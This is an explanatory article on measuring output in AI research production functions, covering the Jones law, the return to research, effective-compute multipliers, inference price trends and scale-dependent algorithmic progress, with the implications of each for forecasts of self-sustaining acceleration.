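# Choosing the output variable for AI research production functions

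## What is a production function for AI research, and what counts as its output?

A production function is a formula that relates the inputs of a process to its output. In a steel mill, the inputs are ore, energy and labour, and the output is tonnes of steel. In AI research, the inputs are people, AI systems that do part of the work, and computing power for experiments. The output is better methods for building AI systems, such as a training procedure that wastes less computation or a network design that learns faster. Economists and forecasters fit these functions to past data to learn how much progress a given increase in research would produce, and whether AI progress could keep speeding up once AI systems do the research.

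AI research produces better methods, which have no natural unit of measurement, unlike steel, which is measured in tonnes. Anyone who fits the production function must therefore choose a measurable quantity, the output variable, to represent improvements in methods. Researchers have used several output variables, and the choice affects their conclusions.

### Compute, loss, benchmarks and algorithmic efficiency

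Most of the candidates come from how developers build and test language models, the systems behind chatbots. A developer trains such a model by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting its internal numbers so that it gradually improves at predicting the next piece of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and inference compute is the number used to run the finished model.

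Loss measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better. Some loss always remains because text can't be predicted perfectly. The reducible loss is the part that more compute or better methods can remove. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a scoring rule. Unlike loss, which measures only how well a model predicts, a benchmark tests what the model can do with its training.

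Better methods let a developer reach the same loss or benchmark score with less training compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore define algorithmic efficiency, written A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A method that halves this compute doubles A. One simple version of their measure uses the training time it takes to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A doubled about nine and a half times. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by A, so doubling A with the same chips increases effective compute as much as doubling the chips with the same methods.

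The formulas below use elasticities, the standard tool for relating proportional changes. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. In a power function Y = X^a, the elasticity is the exponent a, whatever the size of X. If research progress is a power function of the number of researchers with an elasticity of 0.5, then 1% more researchers speed up progress by about 0.5%, and twice as many researchers make it 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as fast.

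### The Jones law of motion

The usual formula for research comes from growth economics. Several models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found this at odds with the record of the industrialised countries and proposed a modified model that fits it. Forecasters have since carried the resulting equation over to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

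dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the current level of technology, most commonly measured by algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising. R is research input, the total effort going into research at that moment. The constant δ sets the overall scale, and its value depends on the units used for R and time.

The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to research input. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, interprets it in terms of duplication, where researchers working at the same time partly repeat each other's work, so doubling their number may less than double the rate of innovation. There is no such loss when λ = 1. Tadepalli caps λ at one, while Jones allows any positive value.

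The exponent β is idea difficulty, and its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

(dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

The left side is now the growth rate of A. With R constant, a 1% rise in A lowers that growth rate by about β%. If β were zero, a research team of constant size could keep up exponential growth for ever. With β = 1 the same team adds the same absolute amount each year, so that A goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and its proportional growth fades. Above one, even the yearly additions shrink. Tadepalli gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, among them the removal of duplicated text from web-scraped training data. A lab can make that improvement once. (Some papers write φ for 1 − β; the equation is the same.)

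R also has to be constructed, because it combines different kinds of input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines research compute and cognitive labour in a function whose key parameter is how easily one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues assume a single index and show that, if labs spend efficiently, it grows at the spending-weighted average of its inputs' growth rates. For example, if a lab spends 60% of its budget on experimental compute growing at 50% a year and 40% on staff growing at 25%, its research input grows at about 40% a year.

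### The return to research

In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit the Jones law, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) single out the ratio r = λ/β, the return to research. This return is higher when extra effort speeds progress more (a high λ) and when past progress slows later progress less (a low β).

The ratio has a convenient property. Write g_A for the growth rate of A and g_R for the growth rate of R. Taking logarithms of the divided equation and differentiating with respect to time gives

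d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

Under steady growth g_A is constant, so the left side is zero and

g_A / g_R = λ/β = r

The growth rates of research input and A are then enough to estimate r. If research input doubles every twelve months and A doubles every eight, r is 1.5. r is also the number of times output doubles per doubling of cumulative research input, because cumulative input grows at the same rate as R when R grows exponentially.

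Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is a good test. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) put the growth of chip density at around 35% a year for nearly half a century. Over that time, the research effort behind it rose more than 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year. Dividing the growth rate of chip density by that of research effort gives an r of about 5. Jones's estimate of β for the same case is roughly 0.2, which with λ = 1 also gives an r of about 5.

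Erdil and colleagues call this division of growth rates the "naive method" and recommend it only for rough estimates. It can mislead when λ is small and growth is not steady. It also gives only the ratio, and estimating λ and β separately requires values of A on at least four dates. Cunningham and colleagues accept the method for AI because algorithmic progress has historically been smooth, but they do not expect it to work if AI-driven research makes growth unsteady. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the same comparison, using the number of human researchers as the measure of research input. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above one. Other published estimates of r for software fall both above and below one.

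### Why one is the threshold

As long as people do the research, growth does not start to accelerate when r passes 1. Chip research had an r of about 5, yet chip density grew at a steady exponential rate. Denser chips helped engineers design the next generation, but they did not increase the number of engineers in proportion.

The threshold appears when research output becomes research input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an explainer from the research organisation of that name, sets out the simplest case. AI systems do all the research, and the stock of compute that runs them, c, stays constant. Research input is then compute multiplied by the efficiency of the AI systems, R = cA. Putting this into the Jones law gives a growth rate of

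(dA/dt)/A = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (r > 1), the growth rate rises as A rises. For example, if λ − β = 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months, the second takes about 8.5 and the third takes 6. In theory, infinitely many doublings would take less than three and a half years in total. If λ − β = −0.5, successive doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, so growth slows. If r = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

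Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that speeds up in this way while human labour and physical compute stay fixed. The acceleration need not last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r must eventually drop below one as AI runs into computational and physical limits, and that no real process reaches the infinity in the equations.

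All of this depends on the assumption that R = cA, which means that doubling A, the measure of output, doubles the effective number of researchers. Chan and colleagues consider two cases. If A is inference efficiency, the assumption follows almost by definition, because halving the compute it takes to run a model of a given ability lets the same chips run twice as many copies. If A is training efficiency, the same chips now produce a more capable model, but the number of copies need not change. R = cA then holds only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". Yet they note that existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own data don't quite measure the quantity in the model, because its computer vision data concern training efficiency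 and its reinforcement learning data concern how many examples a system needs.

The simple case also leaves out experiments. If progress depends on running them, and better software does not greatly reduce the compute they need, then a larger AI workforce on the same chips achieves less than R = cA implies. Epoch AI says the model would then overstate the case for acceleration.

A more general version makes this assumption explicit by letting research input R respond to output A with some elasticity m, so that R = cA^m. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λm−β), and progress accelerates when m × r is above one. This product is the loop gain, which multiplies the elasticities around the loop from research output to better AI to more research output. Cunningham and colleagues split m into two parts, the response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency and the response of research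 input to AI capabilities. The familiar threshold of r = 1 is the special case where those two parts multiply to one.

The choice of unit changes r but not the loop gain. Suppose one analyst records output as A and another records the same history as B = A². Every doubling of A is two doublings of B, so the second analyst reports a return twice as large, for example an r of 1.4 instead of 0.7. But research input responds half as strongly to B as it does to A, so the loop gain is the same. Tadepalli makes the general point that the technology level "has no natural units", so data can pin down the separate elasticities only up to a common scale, whereas the combined ratios that include the feedback do not depend on the scale. An r above one therefore implies self-sustaining acceleration only if the output variable has m = 1 or more, and fitting r cannot show whether it does.

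### From patents to four families of measure

Economists faced the problem of choosing units long before AI. Patents are hard to use as a measure of output, even though offices count them and test each one for novelty. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, explains that patents differ enormously in value, many cover minor improvements, and there is no good way to weight them. In the early 1950s Jacob Schmookler compared patent totals with total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. He found little correlation and came to treat patents as an index of inventive activity, closer to an input than an output. Total factor productivity itself became a common output measure, but it is calculated as a remainder, not observed directly. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of its growth in China after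 1978, one of 3.6% a year and one near zero, that differ largely because they start from different series for national output. Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity for the American economy as a whole and physical outputs, such as chip density and crop yields, for narrower cases. They asked "What are the units of ideas?" and answered by convention, counting as one idea whatever raises productivity by a constant percentage, which they admit is "just a convenient definition".

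For AI research, four families of measure are in use.

- Compute savings hold performance fixed, at a chosen loss or benchmark score, and record how much less training compute reaches it.
- Loss at fixed compute holds the training budget fixed and records how far the prediction error falls.
- Benchmark gains hold the test fixed and record how much better newer models do on it.
- Counts of adopted innovations hold fixed the rule for what qualifies as one adopted change, and record how many changes meet it.

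Only the first family is already in the multiplicative form that the Jones law requires. A loss approaches a floor, a percentage score stops at 100, and a count goes up by ones, so an analyst has to transform each of them before fitting the law. Erdil and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing between a series X, its logarithm and its exponential: use the version that would eventually grow exponentially if research input did. The rule doesn't fix the base of the exponential. For example, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by raising e to the power of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Raising 2 to the same power would satisfy the rule equally well, but if the result served as the output variable, the estimated r would be about 30% lower for the same scores.

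## How is research output measured as savings in compute?

Researchers express a compute saving as an effective-compute multiplier, the factor by which an improvement in methods cuts the compute needed for the same performance.

### The effective-compute multiplier

To calculate a multiplier, choose a level of performance P and keep it fixed. Find the least training compute that reached P at an earlier date and the least that reached it at a later date, then divide:

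M = C_earlier(P) / C_later(P)

Suppose the least compute needed to train a model to a certain loss was 8 × 10^23 operations in 2022 and 2 × 10^23 in 2024. The ratio M is then 4, so algorithmic efficiency A has quadrupled in two years, or doubled each year.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) is an early use of this method in AI. Hernandez and Brown fixed performance at the level of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then counted the operations that later classifiers each needed in training to match that figure, multiplying the operations per image by the images per pass through the collection and the number of passes.

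AlexNet trained for 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed about 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass, so M = 22 × 2 = 44. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so it reduced total compute by only a factor of 4.3.

A factor of 44 over seven years is about 1.7 a year, and Hernandez and Brown estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Most later studies also report a doubling or halving time. If the compute needed halves every T months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year.

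Hernandez and Brown also estimated the growth in effective compute by multiplying the saving by the growth in physical compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 25-fold and the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, which gave them a 7.5-million-fold rise. This calculation assumes that a saving found on a modest image classifier also applies to the largest training runs in other fields, and they call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

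### How much depends on the chosen level

Even this simple comparison depends on details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its designers had stopped there, the multiplier would have been 30 instead of 44. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how much each training step changes the later models' internal numbers. This often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy.

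The choice of P can matter more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated the halving time at several levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only the model's single best guess. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, every 6.7 months at 80%, and every 0.7 months at 88%, which was close to the best models of the time. Early designs could reach an easy level with somewhat more compute, so the saving there looks moderate, but they might need an almost unlimited amount to match the best recent models, which makes nearly all the improvement at that level look algorithmic.

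Hernandez and Brown had also worried about this, so they repeated their comparison at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 classifier. They got a doubling time of 17 months, almost the same as before. The two results are compatible because Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates change little between 60% and 80% accuracy and fall steeply only near the frontier. An accuracy level that several generations of models have passed therefore gives a steadier estimate than the current record.

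An older performance level has its own drawback, because it leaves out the progress made in first reaching that level. No system before AlexNet had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to get there. Hernandez and Brown therefore think the 44-fold figure may strongly understate progress in image classification over the period.

With recent language models, the main difficulty is a shortage of data. Anson Ho, in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, calls the direct comparison the "lines on a graph" approach. Researchers plot the training compute of roughly equally capable models against their release dates and read the rate of progress from the slope. Often only a handful of models qualify, and the slope can be implausibly steep. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth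 of the training compute. A fivefold saving each month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, over a year.

### Fitting one equation to many models

The alternative is to fit a single equation to many models at once, whatever their size or score. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it learned from:

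L = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the amount of training text. L₀ is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and a, b, p and q are constants to estimate. (In practice they left L₀ out, because their data pinned it down poorly and including it barely changed the result.)

They then let methods improve with time. In their equation, a model released t years after a reference date performs as if it had N × e^(nt) parameters and had been trained on D × e^(dt) units of text. They want to estimate n and d, the rates of progress. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d. For example, if better methods double effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute doubles one and a half times a year, or once every eight months.

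Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on standard collections of text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, so part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of equation.

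Erdil and Besiroglu had used the same idea on ImageNet. Their equation makes accuracy depend on effective compute, whose logarithm is a weighted sum of the year and the logarithm of physical compute, and on a similar term for data. The doubling time is then the number of years that adds as much to effective compute as one doubling of physical compute does:

T = ln 2 × (weight on compute) / (weight on year)

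Their weights of 0.154 and 0.159 give about eight months. The average over many resampled versions of the dataset was nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

A fitted equation uses far more data than a direct comparison, and it doesn't depend on a single level of performance. But it can produce multipliers that nobody has observed. Ho and colleagues' rates imply that better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, but they don't see a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They warn against extrapolating the trend over many years, partly because the size of a saving can depend on the scale of training.

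### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

In these equations, algorithmic progress is the improvement left over after accounting for compute and data, like total factor productivity in economics.

The subtraction is easiest to see in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure performance by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, here 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this figure for leading models. Their formula is

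g_A = g_H / γ − g_C

where g_H, g_C and g_A are the growth rates of time horizon, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. γ is the elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute when methods stay the same. They estimated γ at about 0.45 from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built with nearly the same methods.

For example, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. With γ at 0.454, that growth requires effective compute to grow about 13.7-fold a year. If physical compute grows fourfold, algorithmic progress accounts for the remaining factor of 3.4. Using their own data on compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimated a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37.

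An error in estimated compute growth causes an opposite error in this remainder. If physical compute in the example really grew threefold a year, algorithmic progress would be 4.6-fold instead of 3.4-fold. If compute grew fivefold, algorithmic progress would be 2.7-fold. Such errors are likely, because developers often do not publish how much compute they used. Erdil and Besiroglu describe estimating it either by counting the operations that the model's design implies, or by multiplying the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. When they could not work out that fraction, they often assumed 30%. If the chips ran at 45%, the estimate would be a third too low.

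Errors in compute estimates distort growth rates only if their proportional size changes over time. If chips run closer to their peak speed each year, outsiders who keep assuming 30% of peak will underestimate the growth of compute and mistake the difference for better methods. Cunningham and colleagues describe compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain, and list training compute since then among the data they would most like developers to release.

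Random errors in individual compute estimates also bias a fitted equation, causing it to underestimate the effect of compute on performance. Because compute has risen over time, the time trend absorbs part of that effect, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high. Ho and colleagues' study is less exposed to this bias because it uses parameter counts and dataset sizes instead of compute estimates.

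It has a different weakness, which Ho acknowledges in the Epoch AI post. The equation assumes that all models released on the same date used equally good methods, although some labs have better algorithms and data than others. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation will count gains from methods as gains from compute. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower, an argument Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

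### From pretraining to the whole stack

Ho and colleagues' figure of 8.4 months covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers then train the model further to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length before answering. An estimate for the "whole stack" also includes the gains from post-training, which can be large. Ho and colleagues list estimates of 5- to 30-fold gains for single post-training techniques and roughly tenfold gains for the first reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks.

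Loss on ordinary text barely reflects such improvements. Time horizon does reflect them because METR tests finished models on tasks, so Cunningham and colleagues list the estimate of 3.5 times a year as one for the entire stack. Ho labels it "mostly pre-training" because there is little public data on how much compute post-training uses. Both labels have some justification, since the performance data in Whitfill and colleagues' calculation include post-training but the compute data may leave much of it out. If developers have been spending a growing share of compute on post-training, the calculation counts some of that spending as algorithmic progress.

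Ho's best guess for the whole stack is a saving of about ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is a judgement rather than a new fit, and it draws on several studies with central estimates between about 3 and 20 times a year. A simple comparison gives a lower range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores in earlier GPT models to estimate a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

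| Source | Performance measure | Saving per year | Interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7× | none given | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on text, pretraining only | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) | 8.4 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) | 6.6 months |
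| Epoch AI | Judgement across several studies | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 3.6 months |

The rates in the table cover different periods and different parts of training, so the gap between 2.7 and 10 need not mean that either figure is wrong. Ho thinks progress may also have sped up since post-training became important. In a production function, research input and output should cover the same work over the same years. If an analyst uses output growth for the whole stack, the input should include the people and compute that went into post-training.

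### Better algorithms or better data

A tenfold saving in compute each year is hard to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. DeepSeek-V3 does have a different internal layout and other refinements, but Ho doubts that these could account for a millionfold gain.

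One explanation is that most of the gain comes from better training data. In the Epoch AI post, Ho credits the best version of this argument to the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on web text with little cleaning. They now filter it heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully, and add synthetic text, written by other models, for the tasks they want a model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for post-training, and Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over a billion dollars. A model trained on better data reaches the same score with less compute, and every method described above records this as a rise in A.

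Ho and colleagues' 2024 study shows that language models came to need less text to reach the same loss, but its equation cannot distinguish better text from algorithms that use text better. The image classifiers in Hernandez and Brown's main result all learned from the ImageNet photographs, so better data cannot account for much of the 44-fold saving in compute. Better methods on that fixed collection reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The rates for language models are well above this, as one would expect if better data had contributed a large share of their gains, though the two fields also differ in other ways.

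The compute savings from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, depend on whether the larger model's training is counted. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early language model from Google, and took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the small model, which here gives a multiplier of more than 30. With BERT's training included, reaching this level of capability took slightly more compute than training BERT alone. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but it doesn't let a developer reach a new one with the same compute.

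Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, which is also evidence that data isn't the whole explanation. Part of the measured progress may instead come from growth in compute, because some methods save a larger factor in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports this effect. Ho thinks both causes matter but isn't sure that either one fits the numbers. The data explanation better fits the fact that capabilities improved over the year before Ho's post, although training compute grew little.

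A team that finds a better way to filter text has done research, so its result belongs in the production function's output, whether or not the work is called "algorithmic". But if A includes gains from better data while R counts only a lab's researchers and chips, R omits spending on outside data suppliers. If that spending has grown faster than the rest of the research effort, R will understate the growth of research input, and the estimated return to research will be too high.

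### Compute to train and compute to run

All these rates concern training compute, which a developer can trade for inference compute. It can train a small model for much longer than usual, which makes training less efficient but produces a model that needs less compute to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold. A developer that does this appears to get worse on a training measure and better on an inference measure, even if its researchers have discovered nothing.

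For image classifiers, training and inference efficiency improved at similar rates. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a classifier at AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, halving every 15 months, while the compute needed to train one halved every 16 months. But they had far fewer data points for inference.

With language models, outsiders seldom know how many operations an answer takes, but they can see what it costs. The price of running a benchmark is roughly the number of operations, multiplied by the cost of an operation and by the seller's markup. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the number of operations. They combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how much text each model read and wrote during a benchmark, and fitted

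log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × (transformed score) + b₂ × time

The coefficient b₂ is the rate at which the price changes at a fixed score. The main sample includes only models on the price-performance frontier, which excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

To limit the effect of markups, they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have to compete on price. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score on these models fell 4.6-fold a year. The hardware needed for a given amount of computing also became about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a 3.2-fold yearly gain from better methods, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The figure for a competition mathematics benchmark was 3.3.

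The estimate comes from 35 price observations and depends heavily on which models are in the sample. With all 72 observations of open-weight models, including those off the frontier, the GPQA price fell only 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper hardware alone would produce. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers were designing many of those models for other goals, such as speed. The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. Across open and closed models together, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

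Raw prices fall much faster than 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli cites declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Cheaper hardware and shrinking markups explain part of the gap. On the mathematics benchmark, the price for all frontier models, open and closed, fell 11.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' method splits this into factors of 3.3 for better methods, 1.43 for cheaper hardware and about 2.5 for shrinking markups. They infer the markup factor from the slower fall in price among open models.

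The estimates also differ because they measure different prices. The larger figures track the price per token (a word or piece of a word), while Gundlach and colleagues track the price of completing a benchmark. Newer reasoning models write many more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model uses five times as many tokens, the price of an answer only halves. The larger figures also cover the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

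Training costs show the same difference between money and operations. Hernandez and Brown report that the dollar cost of training a classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold in a public competition that began in 2017. The operations needed to reach that accuracy fell only tenfold in four years. Cheaper cloud computing, faster chips and better use of each chip also reduced the dollar cost.

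After these adjustments, the inference rate of 3.2 times a year is close to the pretraining rate of 2.7, which Tadepalli takes as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. Both intervals are wide, so this is weak evidence. Gundlach and colleagues' adjustments also do not remove the savings from distillation and from training small models for longer, so some of the 3.2 may reflect extra training compute, which a pretraining estimate would count as an input.

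## Does a compute saving found at one scale hold at another?

A single multiplier fully describes a method's compute saving only if the method cuts compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. The fitted equations for language models assume that it does. In Ho and colleagues' equation, for example, a year of progress multiplies effective parameters by the same factor for models of every size.

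On a log-log graph of reducible loss against training compute, each method traces a nearly straight line. An innovation with a constant multiplier shifts the line sideways, parallel to the old one. A scale-dependent innovation, which saves a larger factor in larger runs, also makes the line steeper, so the gap between the lines depends on where one measures it.

### Two curves with different slopes

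Suppose that two methods reach the same reducible loss when each uses 10^16 operations, but that loss falls faster with compute under the new method:

old method: loss = k × (T / 10^16)^(−0.08)

new method: loss = k × (T / 10^16)^(−0.10)

T is training compute and k is the loss at the point where the curves cross. To find the multiplier, take a run of the new method with compute T and ask how much compute the old method needs to match it. Setting the two losses equal gives 10^16 × (T / 10^16)^1.25. Dividing this by T gives

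M = (T / 10^16)^0.25

| Operations used by the new method | Operations the old method needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 0.32 |
| 10^16 | 10^16 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 10^21 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 10^26 | 100 |

The new method uses more compute than the old one in the smallest run, the same amount at 10^16 operations, and a hundredth as much in the largest run. If the exponents were equal and only k differed, T would cancel and the multiplier would be the same in every row.

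Even "the multiplier at 10^20 operations" is ambiguous in this example. It is 10 if the new method uses 10^20 operations, but about 6.3 if the old method does.

Multipliers can also shrink with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study of data filtering, the removal of low-quality text before training. Filtering improved small runs, but its advantage fell as compute grew, and with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

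### The choice of reference algorithm

Suppose a lab adopts the new method at 10^20 operations and then discovers nothing more, but keeps increasing its compute by a factor of 4.2 each year. It reaches 10^24 operations after about six and a half years. Over that time, its multiplier relative to the old method rises from 10 to 100, or 43% a year. An analyst will report steady algorithmic progress if the reference is the old method, but no progress if it is the new one.

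In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and co-authors show that this happens with real designs. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time and carry a running memory forward. Transformers, which can process all the pieces of a training passage at once, then replaced them. Some recent transformers use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network runs for each piece of text.

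The team considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows at the historical rate of 4.2 times a year. The multiplier of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to ordinary transformers. A high rate of progress measured against an old algorithm therefore doesn't imply that today's models are gaining anything from new methods.

### Retraining old and new designs

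The team wanted to explain the 22,000-fold compute saving that Ho and colleagues' rates imply for roughly a decade of language models. They trained old and new designs rather than inferring progress from published models.

They tested individual innovations with ablation experiments, in which a researcher swaps one modern component of a working design for an older equivalent and measures how much more compute the altered design needs. The team started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They set a target loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach, and tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) for each version.

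Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its input, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of representing word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and the now standard rule for adjusting parameters reduced it by a factor of 1.67 relative to a simpler rule. Changing how the learning rate falls during training saved less than 5%. No single innovation reduced compute by as much as a factor of four.

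Multiplying the separate savings also overstates the combined saving. When the team reversed four transformer improvements together, the compute requirement rose by a factor of 1.33, whereas the separate results multiply to 3.55. The team suggests that old components perform worse in a modern design than in the designs they were developed for. Replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 6.3 at this small scale. Including other studies' estimates for better data, better tokenization and mixture of experts brought the total to about 60, still far below 22,000.

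The team then tested whether the savings grow with scale. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same collection of web text, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The modern transformer and a "retro" version without the later improvements had nearly the same slope, while the LSTM's was shallower. Relative to the LSTM, the transformer reduced compute by a factor of 6.3 at about 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at about 3 × 10^16.

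A second scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Large models that followed the earlier advice were therefore trained on too little text. The team calculated this saving from a scaling law rather than measuring it by training models. The efficiency gap between the two rules narrows as compute rises through the range that Kaplan's group tested, then widens in larger runs. The saving stays below tenfold over most of the range from 10^16 to 10^24 operations.

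To estimate total progress, the team extended these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for frontier training runs in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a factor of 725 to the move from LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's rule, and a factor of 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction. Innovations whose savings don't depend on scale contribute a factor of 2.6. This includes a factor of about two for mixture of experts, an estimate the team took from other studies. Multiplying the unrounded factors gives a total of 6,930 for 2012 to 2023.

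The two scale-dependent changes account for a factor of about 2,700 within that total. Because the factors multiply, their share is calculated from logarithms, which gives 89%. A November 2026 revision lowers the total to 3,360 and the scale-dependent factor to 1,309, which makes the share 88%.

Ho and colleagues' 22,000 is about 3.2 times the original total and about 6.5 times the revised one. The team suggests that better data, better ways of splitting text and many small innovations could explain the original gap. They didn't run experiments on data, so their results don't show how much of the progress came from it.

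### How much rests on extrapolation

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates to more than 100,000 times their compute. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the newsletter post that also contains the tenfold estimate for the whole stack. The degree of scale dependence might change with scale, so a slope measured on tiny models may not hold up to the frontier.

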